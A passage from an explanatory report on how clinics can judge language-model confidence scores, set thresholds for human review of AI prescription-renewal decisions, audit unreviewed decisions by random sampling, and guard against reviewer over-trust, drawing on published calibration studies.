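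*R* is the set of right decisions, *W* is the set of wrong ones, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes. The AUC is 1 if every right decision scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The ten renewals form 21 pairs, each with one right and one wrong decision. The right decision scores higher in 9 pairs and the two tie in 7. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 12.5/21, or about 0.60.

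Now suppose the model had given all ten renewals a score of 0.70. Seven of the ten are right, so the calibration error falls to 0, and the Brier score improves slightly, to 0.210. But the AUC is 0.5, so the scores no longer help identify which three renewals are wrong.

The same thing happens with a more accurate model that assigns 0.90 to every case and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is only 0.09, but its scores don't help a reviewer who has time to open one record in ten decide which to open.

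Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a clinic finds that decisions scored 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, it can relabel them 0.75. Relabelling cannot separate decisions that have the same score, so discrimination matters more when a clinic uses scores to choose cases for review.

### Stated confidence on exam questions

In one recent comparison, the stated confidence of large language models looked fairly well calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. After each answer, the model received a second request to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

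| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, so a clinic cannot infer calibration from accuracy. The error also varied by subject, averaging 0.041 across the six models for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Chance probably accounts for some of that spread, since each specialty had only 100 questions.

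Boie and colleagues write that a calibration error of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong. That does not follow, because the measure ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. A model that gives every decision a score of 0.80 and gets 90% of them right has an error of 0.10, but it is underconfident. A low calibration error also does not show that the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

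*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 12 older models and much worse results. The study used 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models divided 100 percentage points among the four options. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

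The paper gives the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers as 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, although its table shows 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Both gaps are small compared with the usual variation in a model's scores. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the scores for its right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Qwen2-7B, the least accurate model, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

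Less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B answered 46% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of about 76%. GPT-4o answered 74% correctly with an average confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident.

That result is hard to reconcile with other tests of GPT-4o. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a single confidence score with each answer, and it averaged 91% confidence with 78% accuracy. The tests used different questions, but they also asked for confidence in different ways. A model that has to divide 100 points among four options may well give its top answer a lower score. A clinic that rewords its request for a score could therefore change the scores without changing the decisions.

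*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested smaller models on questions about medical images and found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. Extra training may do more. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that it improved both calibration and discrimination on similar questions, but a clinic could use this approach only with a model it can train.

The pattern is similar when models read heart tracings for signs of a blocked artery. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% for correct readings and 92.7% for incorrect ones. Its Brier score was 0.400, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always reporting 50% confidence.

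### Explanations of radiology reports for patients

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) used questions that were closer than exam questions to the messages a patient might send. GPT-4o wrote ten questions, in the voice of a patient, about each of 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. Radiologists had helped define the ten types of question, using Reddit posts from people asking about their own reports.

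GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered all 2,000 questions twice, once from the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added, for a total of 12,000 answers. Each time, the model wrote a rationale before the answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 10, so the output resembled a decision record. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each answer as accurate, as ambiguous or incomplete, or as containing a clinically significant error.

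The worst group included an answer to a patient that read "no serious fractures detected". The report listed four broken ribs, and the patient also had a dislocated hip.

The confidence scores hardly varied. The table counts an answer as inadequate if it fell into either of the two lower grades.

| Model | Most common score | Inadequate, all answers | Inadequate, answers with a score of 8 or more |
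|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 (84.0% of answers) | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 (70.9%) | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4 | 10 (69.2%) | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A reader who looked only at answers with a confidence score of 8 or more would have seen almost as many bad answers as a reader who ignored the score.

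The correlation is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration, although Shin and colleagues call the result a calibration deficit. Claude usually rated its confidence 9 out of 10, and 93.8% of its answers were accurate, so on average it was close to well calibrated. Its scores resemble those of the invented model that gives every case 0.90.

In the paper, 88.4% of the worst errors had a confidence score of 8 or more. The paper's error rates imply that about 97% of Claude's answers and roughly 99% of the other models' answers also scored that high. Because the models gave almost every answer a high score, most of their errors got high scores too.

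Claude's scores may have been slightly more informative than the others'. Claude gave a score of 8 or more to only 61.5% of its worst errors (16 of 26), so a low score from it was a reason to look again. But low scores were rare, and the counts are uncertain. The paper's text gives a total of 146 worst errors, while its abstract and table give 131. For Claude, the text gives 26 and the table gives 16.

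Gemini's grading is a bigger problem. Radiologists checked a random sample of 1,200 answers, 17 of which Gemini had put in the worst group. In their final review, they agreed with Gemini on 3 of those 17 and judged 11 accurate. Many of the "worst errors" in the full set may therefore have been acceptable answers that deserved a high confidence score. Grading mistakes would also make the correlation look weaker than it was, but they don't explain why GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers the same confidence score.

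### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, at least on exams. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using nine models and 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The AUC for the token probability of the chosen letter ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 and was higher than the AUC for stated confidence in every model. Similar questions in Chinese and French gave the same general result.

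A clinic should ask for more than one measure of a confidence score's quality. For GPT-4o, stated confidence and token probability had similar Brier scores (0.10 and 0.09), but the AUC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability.

The probabilities still need interpretation because most of them were very high. The cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers rounded to 100%, so even a probability of 97% would have been a sign of doubt. Of the answers above the cut-off, 98% were right, compared with 66% of those below it.

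It is unclear how much a clinic could use this result now. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. They did not test reasoning models or free-text answers, and they expect both to be harder. A clinic could ask GPT-6 Sol for a one-word decision with reasoning switched off and read its probability, but the decision might be less accurate.

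Agreement between repeated answers is available for more models. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society, 20 times each. They compared stated confidence with the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and with a combined score:

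$$\text{combined score}=\max_k\frac{f_k\,\bar c_k}{n}$$

Here $f_k$ is the number of runs that chose option *k*, $\bar c_k$ is the average confidence stated in those runs, and *n* is the number of runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A gets 12 × 80 / 20 = 48. If the other 8 choose B with an average confidence of 90%, B gets 36, and the combined score is 48.

The table gives the AUC for each method.

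| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Agreement over 20 runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Repeating the question turned Gemini's nearly useless score into a good one, but asking Claude once worked slightly better than asking it 20 times. With only 94 cases, most of these differences are too small to trust. GPT-5's results for the other two methods both fall within the 95% confidence interval for its combined score (0.668 to 0.866). Han and colleagues tested the combined score on the same cases they used to devise it, so it may do less well on new ones.

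The repeats are slow and expensive. One run of GPT-5 took about 71 seconds and 6,300 tokens per case, and twenty runs took 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens. About ten runs seemed to be enough, and a clinic could presumably send them all at once to save time, though it would still pay for every token. The delay and expense may be acceptable for a routine renewal, but even one slow run is a problem for a patient with chest pain who is waiting for a triage decision.

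Repeating the questions also did little to correct mistakes. Gemini was 74.5% accurate on the first run and 72.3% accurate when its most common answer out of 20 was used, a difference that could easily be chance. Its answers were very consistent, including many of the wrong ones.

### Results on newer models

Newer models have replaced all the hosted models in these studies. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old, and even GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025. Few studies have tested models released in 2026 on medical tasks.

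*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested how well Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro identified blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude's calibration error was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083, yet their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude may have been too cautious, since it gave low confidence to 18 of its 200 answers while Gemini gave low confidence to none. If caution explains Claude's higher calibration error, a clinic could correct much of that error by relabelling the scores.

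Outside medicine, *Automating data extraction in meta-research* tested several models on extracting details from 43 psychology papers and rating their own confidence. Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence of 0.921 nearly matched its accuracy of 92.6%. Its AUC was 0.767, which means that in a random pair of one correct entry and one error, the error has the higher score nearly a quarter of the time, counting ties as half. That is much better than the radiology results, though in this task the model had the whole source to work from. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier, had an AUC of only 0.620.

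These two studies suggest that stated confidence has become more informative, but they are too few to show this for clinical decisions.

### Long reasoning as a sign of error

Models tend to write more before a wrong answer. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its reasoning averaged 3,648 characters for right answers and 8,118 for wrong ones. The researchers propose treating reasoning under about 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable.

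That threshold is little more than a guess because the model made only seven errors. The general pattern has better support. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, found that reasoning models of different sizes and from different companies usually generated more tokens on questions they got wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same on six sets of mathematics problems, even among answers that finished well within the length limit.

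The obvious explanation for the link between longer reasoning and errors is that hard questions lead to both. Long reasoning might also introduce errors itself, and *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) does not settle which explanation is right. A clinic would need to know before trying to prevent errors by limiting the length of the reasoning, but the cause matters less if the clinic only wants a warning sign.

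Reasoning length has some practical appeal because the companies generally charge for reasoning tokens, so a clinic may be able to count them even if it cannot read them. The clinic would have to compare similar patients, since a patient with 12 medicines will need more reasoning than a patient with one, whether or not the model makes a mistake. The lisinopril renewal would probably have passed this check too, because it looked like an easy case from the data the model received.

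Reading the model's reasoning can reveal a rarer kind of error. In one of the seven wrong answers that Moëll and colleagues examined, about a vomiting newborn, DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct option in its reasoning but then gave a different letter. A reviewer who saw only the letter would have had no reason to suspect this.

### When the patient's history is incomplete

An exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, and one of the listed options is right. In a clinic, the patient may forget to mention a medicine, a search of the records may miss a letter, and the right decision may be to ask another question. Good calibration on exams shows only that a model's confidence scores match its accuracy when the information is complete and the right answer is among the options.

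Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to test this with 500 MedMCQA questions. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.9% and a calibration error of only 0.040. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-5 chose the new option for only 19.2% of the questions. Its average confidence fell to 69.1%, and its calibration error rose to 0.600. Confident errors rose from 3.4% to 18.6% of questions.

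The other models chose the new option in 15.6% to 38.2% of cases, and some did not become less confident. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, but the token probabilities for the same answers averaged 28%, so its stated confidence poorly reflected the probability it assigned to its answers.

The test removed the correct answer from the options but left every detail of the case in place, so it is less like an incomplete history than it sounds. A model that could identify the correct answer would have little reason to report insufficient information, and might reasonably pick the nearest remaining option. GPT-5 rarely abstained, but the fall in its confidence suggests that the change had some effect.

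A second part of the study has a similar weakness. The researchers added warnings to the original questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. GPT-5's confidence changed by about one percentage point. But the questions were not missing any information, and GPT-5's accuracy did not fall, so there was little reason for its confidence to change.

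Some evidence suggests that confidence scores can be useful on real patient data. In patients with hip impingement, *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found a strong positive relationship between GPT-5's confidence and its accuracy. But DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave high confidence to wrong decisions based on flawed reasoning, and Grok 4's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

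A more direct test would be to rerun some of the clinic's own correct renewals without the potassium result and see whether the score falls.

Even then, a gap can lower the score only if the model can detect it, and the lisinopril inputs contained no sign of the hospital's letter. Stated confidence, token probability and agreement all depend on those inputs, so there was no reason to expect any of them to drop.

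The clinic can allow for such gaps only by checking many of its decisions against the full chart. If reviewers check 100 renewals with a score of 0.94 and the score is accurate, they should find about 6 errors, but they could easily find anywhere from 2 to 11. To measure the error rate to within two percentage points, they would need to check about 540 renewals.

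## Choosing which decisions people review

A clinic that uses confidence scores to escalate cases has to choose a *threshold*, the score below which a person reviews the decision. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's "reject option", which predates language models and formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a clinic's model handles 1,000 renewals and gets 50 wrong. The clinic reviews the 200 renewals with confidence scores below 0.90, which contain 30 of the errors. A random 200 would contain about 10, so choosing by score triples the number of errors per chart reviewed.

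The table adds invented results for other cut-offs, under the assumptions that a review takes four minutes and that reviewers catch every error they see.

| Review everything below | Renewals reviewed | Errors among them | Errors that go through | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 3 hours |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 7 hours |
| 0.90 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 13 hours |
| 0.95 | 450 | 40 | 10 | 30 hours |
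| No cut-off, review all | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 67 hours |

Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 would send the lisinopril renewal, which scored 0.94, for review. But the clinic would have to review 250 more renewals to find 10 more errors, and another 550 to find the last 10. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong renewal can do, so a clinic might reasonably set a higher one for lisinopril than for a moisturiser. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports much the same kinds of figures for a diagnostic system at a range of cut-offs, and a clinic could ask a vendor for a table of them before choosing a cut-off.

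The invented scores are fairly good, with an AUC of about 0.75, which is better than most models' stated confidence in published tests. With real scores, the trade-off can be much worse. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits of medical-imaging models whose stated confidence on *wrong* answers averaged between 0.82 and 0.97. Near the top of that range, even a cut-off of 0.95 would let many errors through without review.

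*Just how sure are you?* measured the trade-off between flagging fewer answers and catching more errors for MedGemma on medical image questions, using the same low cut-off for three kinds of confidence score. The model's own stated confidence flagged 0.1% of answers and caught almost no errors. Combining the model's replies to several differently worded prompts flagged 4.6% of answers and caught 9.9% of the errors. After extra training, the model's score flagged 10.6% of answers, more than nine in ten of which were wrong, and caught 49.8% of the errors.

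A clinic cannot reuse one model's confidence cut-off for another, because the same number can flag almost nothing or a tenth of the workload. With the best of the three scores, half the errors still went unflagged, even on the kind of question the model had been trained on. On the hardest of the unfamiliar questions, the trained score had an AUC of 0.514, so reviewers would have done about as well picking answers at random.

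Flagged cases can go to another model before they go to a person. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a language model settled 76.5% of lung-nodule cases and passed the rest to a specialist image model. *ConfTriage* still calls for an audit of the stated confidence and a route back to a human reader before anyone uses such a system on patients.

### Errors above the cut-off

With the cut-off at 0.90, even if reviewers catch every error in the 200 flagged renewals, 20 errors remain among the 800 that nobody opens. To catch any of those, the clinic has to open some of the 800.

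A random sample of 100 decisions above the confidence cut-off contains 2.5 errors on average. About 7% of such samples contain none, and a clinic that drew one of these could easily conclude that all decisions above the cut-off were safe.

American laboratories have worked under a similar rule for years. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a supervisor to confirm every cervical smear that a screener reads as abnormal, the equivalent of reviewing every flagged case. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the smears read as negative. It must choose them at random, include some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer, and finish re-examining them before reporting the results. A 10% sample of the 800 unflagged renewals would be 80 charts, with 2 errors on average and a 12% chance of containing none.

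The smear rule's timing is worth copying where a clinic can manage it, because checking sampled renewals before the prescriptions go out also protects the patients in the sample.

### Estimating the error rate

A clinic that reviews only flagged cases can overestimate or underestimate the model's error rate. In the example, the true rate is 5%. Reviewers find 30 errors in the 200 flagged renewals, so if the clinic uses only those renewals, it gets 15%, three times the true rate. If it instead assumes that every renewal it did not review was correct, it counts 30 errors in 1,000 and gets 3%.

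Reviewing only the flagged cases can also hide trends, which is a more serious problem. If an update to the clinic's software makes the chart search miss more letters, errors above the cut-off could rise from 20 to 40 while the flagged cases still contain 30 errors in 200. The clinic would have no sign that anything had changed.

Adding a random sample helps only if the clinic analyses it correctly. The 200 flagged cases and 100 sampled ones contain 32.5 errors on average, and dividing by 300 gives an estimated error rate of 10.8%. That estimate is still far too high because flagged cases make up two-thirds of the reviews but only a fifth of the renewals.

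The remedy is to weight each error by the inverse of the probability that the clinic would review that case:

$$\hat E=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\hat E$ is the estimated number of errors and *S* is the set of reviewed cases. $e_i$ is 1 if decision *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of reviewing it. The clinic reviews every flagged renewal, so $\pi_i$ is 1 and each error counts once. It reviews 100 of the other 800, so $\pi_i$ is 1/8 and each error counts as eight, representing itself and seven in charts that nobody opened. If the sample contains two errors, the estimate is 30 + 16 = 46. If it contains three, the estimate is 54. Over many samples, the estimates average 50, the true number of errors.

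The estimate from one sample can still be far from the true number of errors. Its standard deviation is about 12 errors, and a sample with no errors gives an estimate of 30.

The method also depends on random selection with known probabilities. If a reviewer picks out charts that look interesting, the selection probability $\pi_i$ is unknown. If the clinic never reviews a certain kind of case, such as renewals requested at weekends, no weighting can account for the errors in those cases. Within those limits, the clinic can sample unevenly, for example by checking half of the lisinopril renewals and one in 20 of the moisturiser renewals, as long as it stores the probability with each case.

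*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used this kind of weighting in an audit of a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A clinician checked a sample drawn about equally from four groups, which made up 82.1%, 8.2%, 5.8% and 4.0% of the full set of 552 cases. Without weights, the rarest group would have counted about as much as the largest in the agreement between the clinician and the reference answers. The audit therefore weighted each case by its group's share of the full set divided by that group's share of the sample, so a case from the largest group counted about 20 times as much as one from the smallest.

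### Reviewers who miss errors

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every error in front of them. Suppose they catch only 60%, a figure chosen for the arithmetic.

| | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught among the 200 flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Errors caught in a random 100 of the other 800, on average | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Errors that reach patients, on average | 17.5 | 30.5 |
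| Chance of finding no errors in the random sample | 7% | 21% |
| Weighted estimate of all errors, on average | 50 | 30 |

Most of the errors now reach patients, although the clinic reviews 300 renewals in every 1,000. The estimate is also wrong, because weighting corrects for which cases people review but not for the errors they miss.

The clinic could review more cases or review the same cases better. If it raises the cut-off to 0.95, reviewers see 10 more errors and catch 6 of them, but they have to do 250 more reviews. If it keeps the cut-off at 0.90 and finds a way to raise the catch rate from 60% to 80%, reviewers also catch 6 more of the flagged errors, with no extra reviews. Raising the cut-off may catch fewer than 6 more errors, since reviewers with more than twice as many flagged charts may read each one less carefully.

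Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in flagged cases than in ordinary ones. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) notes that escalated cases are more likely to be ambiguous, so clinicians may judge them less consistently. Handing a case to a clinician may also do harm in itself. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model.

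### When a sample contains no errors

Suppose reviewers check 250 randomly chosen renewals and find nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be about 1.2%. In a clinic that renews 5,000 prescriptions a month, that would be 60 wrong renewals.

The figure comes from the *rule of three*. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all right is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding no errors:

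$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

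*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* has an example closer to triage. A hospital short of heart monitors moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to unmonitored beds, and the first 100 come to no harm. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Few hospitals would accept that risk of a cardiac arrest in an unmonitored bed.

The same limit applies to the unlucky sample in the renewal example. A clinic that finds no errors in 100 of the 800 unflagged renewals can conclude only that the error rate among them is probably below 3%, which is consistent with the example's true rate of 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 reviews without an error. It makes sense to do this calculation for any fixed quota of reviews, including those in Utah's renewal pilot, before using an error-free result to justify fewer reviews.

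Reviewers may also report no errors because they missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 250 reviews that find none are compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%.

### Letting the audit move the cut-off

A cut-off chosen in January may be wrong by June, when the clinic has a new model or different patients. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a way to adjust it continuously. The clinic decides what share of the model's errors it will allow to escape review. It then reviews everything below the cut-off, spot-checks the rest at random, and moves the cut-off each time a reviewer finds an error:

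$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\eta\,(1-\pi_t-\alpha)\,\frac{e_t H_t}{\pi_t}$$

In this formula, $\tau_t$ is the current cut-off, $\alpha$ is the share of errors allowed to escape, and $\eta$ sets the step size. $\pi_t$ is the probability of review, which is 1 below the cut-off and a small fixed number above it. $H_t$ is 1 if someone reviews the case and $e_t$ is 1 if the decision is wrong, so the cut-off moves only when a reviewer finds an error.

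With a limit of 20%, spot checks of one case in eight, and a step size of 0.005, an error found by a spot check raises the cut-off by 0.005 × (1 − 0.125 − 0.2) × 8 = 0.027. An error found among the flagged cases lowers it by 0.001. In the renewal example, 1,000 cases would produce about 2.5 upward steps and 30 downward ones, so the cut-off would rise by nearly 0.04, from 0.90 to about 0.94. It should rise, because 17.5 of the 50 errors (35%) were escaping review, which is above the 20% limit.

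Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review gets close to the limit however poor the scores are. The difference is at most

$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $\gamma$ is the spot-check probability and *n* is the expected number of errors the model has made so far. For a clinic this can be slow. With the numbers above, the guarantee comes within 10 percentage points of the limit only after 2,080 errors, or about 41,600 renewals. A step size ten times larger cuts that to 5,600 renewals, but then a single confident error raises the cut-off by 0.27, and the reviewers' workload would swing wildly. These are worst-case figures, and in practice the method may settle much sooner.

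The guarantee still holds when scores are bad, but people have to review more decisions. If some errors get the model's highest score and errors can arrive in any order, such as in a sudden run after an update, Gibbs and colleagues' results imply that no cut-off method can guarantee that at most 20% of errors escape review unless people review about 80% of all decisions. If errors arrive at a steady rate, the clinic in the example could meet the same limit by reviewing 450 of 1,000 decisions.

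In the experiments, the escape rates were mostly close to the chosen limits. None of the tasks was medical, and in the tests on harmful replies the confidence scores were far more informative than a clinic can count on. On one set, they averaged 0.83 for safe replies and 0.05 for unsafe ones. The method also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If a reviewer misses an error, it reaches the patient and the method does not adjust the cut-off.

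### Checking the state of the case

A clinic can also flag cases for reasons unrelated to the confidence score, such as disagreement between two models. In the study of patient messages, agreement between two models was fairly reliable when both chose self-care but unreliable when both chose urgent review by a clinician. The test set had only 26 emergencies, too few to judge how reliable agreement is in those cases.

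Another way to choose decisions for review is to look for problems in the case itself. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sends a diagnosis for review if its score is low, if the symptoms in the notes do not support it, or if the language of the notes makes a misreading likely. A rule like this could have stopped the lisinopril renewal, whatever its score, because the blood test was out of date.

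Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, compared the two approaches directly. They wrote 40 scenarios by hand, covering notes, questions about evidence, patient messages and calls to a nurse line. Each came in two wordings and five versions, which makes 400 simulated episodes:

- The *clean* version is complete and unambiguous.
- In the *missing* version, a fact needed for the decision is gone.
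- The *stale* version adds an out-of-date summary after the newer information.
- The *conflict* version adds a contradiction, or a patient who plays down a worrying symptom.
- In the *late-risk* version, a danger sign arrives after the request.

For each episode, the model had to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate, and had to give a confidence score and a short reason. The right choice depends on the version of the episode. For a routine thyroid prescription request, the model should answer if the information is complete, ask for clarification if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient then reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss.

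The five models were small and open, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, chose acceptably in 97% of clean episodes but 78% of those with a conflict. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 91% to zero. It did as well with stale summaries as in clean episodes, so not every change to the record lowered its score.

The models' stated confidence was little help in deciding when to step in. Their average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong choices. Zheng and colleagues used 80 of the episodes to search for the best rule based on confidence alone, and for all five models the rule they chose left every decision unchanged.

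They then built a controller that adds up four signals:

$$R=w_u(1-\text{confidence})+w_cC+w_mM+w_hH$$

*C*, *M* and *H* are each 1 if a text search finds signs of a conflict, missing information or a high-risk symptom, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The *w* terms are weights. If *R* is high enough, the controller escalates the case whatever the model chose. If *R* is moderate, the controller changes an answer into a request for clarification.

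The table gives results on the other 320 episodes, 100 of which called for escalation.

| Model | Missed escalations, plain prompt | Missed, prompt about uncertainty | Missed, with controller | Unneeded escalations, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 90% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
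| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 32% | 24% | 7% |

Without the controller, unneeded escalations never exceeded 2%. Zheng and colleagues scored the models by adding one point for each correct decision about whether to escalate, subtracting one for each unneeded escalation and subtracting five for each missed one. With the controller, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 76 of the 100 cases that needed it and 16 of the 220 that did not. Its score rose from 0.375 to (76 + 204 − 16 − 5 × 24) / 320 = 0.45. That gain disappeared when the researchers left out episodes with more than one acceptable action, but the other four models still improved.

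The confidence score did not consistently improve the controller. Without it, the controller did as well for four of the models and better for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 0.55.

This is decent evidence against relying on confidence alone, at least for small models, but weak evidence for this controller, because the researchers wrote its search phrases knowing what the scenarios contained. In a test of 30 of those phrases, the searches matched all 30 as originally written but none after rewording. For example, "shortness of breath" set off an alarm, but "dyspnea", the medical word for it, did not. One search for a numb arm matched letters inside the words "pharmacy, lot number".

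A single author also decided which actions counted as right, no clinician checked them, and the 320 test episodes are variations on only 32 scenarios. The study did not test any of the large hosted models that a clinic would probably rent. Qwen3.5-9B missed far fewer escalations than Qwen3-1.7B, so a leading model might need much less help.

Like the score, a controller of this kind would have missed the hospital's letter in the lisinopril case, because it reads only the text the model received.

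### Prompts about uncertainty

An easier approach is to tell the model to be careful. In their second prompt, Zheng and colleagues asked it to check for missing, stale and conflicting information and for late signs of danger. They also told it that a missed escalation does more harm than an unneeded one, and asked for honest confidence scores.

The longer prompt helped Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B but made Gemma-3-4B worse. Gemma escalated 52 of the 100 cases that needed it, down from 64. In the clean episodes that called for escalation, its rate fell from 33% to zero. The checklist made Gemma more likely to ask for clarification, which is cautious but wrong when a patient needs help immediately.

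In one episode, Gemma was asked to give a patient more potassium. The morning's blood test had shown a low level, 3.1 mmol/L, but a newer test showed 5.9 and was flagged as possibly distorted by damaged blood cells. Gemma correctly identified the danger in its written reason, but it declined the request with a confidence of 0.95 instead of escalating it. A clinic that reviewed only escalated cases and those with low confidence scores would not have reviewed this decision.

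## When reviewers believe a wrong decision

A clinic can pick the right cases for review and still send out wrong prescriptions if the reviewer approves them. *Over-trust*, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong decision because the system recommended it or its record looks convincing. Reviewers also miss errors when they skim, but over-trust can affect even a reviewer who reads the full record.

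Several features of the lisinopril record encourage a reviewer to approve the renewal. The output field already contains "Renew", so the reviewer can approve with one click but has to justify a refusal. The rationale can make it feel as if someone has already checked everything that matters, and the confidence score of 0.94 makes a second look seem like wasted effort. If the service had added a link to the clinic's protocol, a reviewer might have taken the link as a sign that the renewal complied with the protocol, even though it didn't.

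Reviewers can reasonably give stored rationales and confidence scores some weight, because most renewals are right and a reviewer who reopened every question would save the clinic no time. The rationales and scores become dangerous when they increase reviewers' acceptance of wrong decisions about as much as their acceptance of right ones.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Suppose a model makes 1,000 renewal decisions, 950 right and 50 wrong, and two reviewers each approve 970 of them. The first approves all 950 right decisions and 20 wrong ones. The second approves 920 right decisions and all 50 wrong ones. They have the same approval rate, but the first catches 30 errors, while the second catches none and blocks 30 good renewals. Agreement rates from live services likewise don't measure how many errors reviewers catch.

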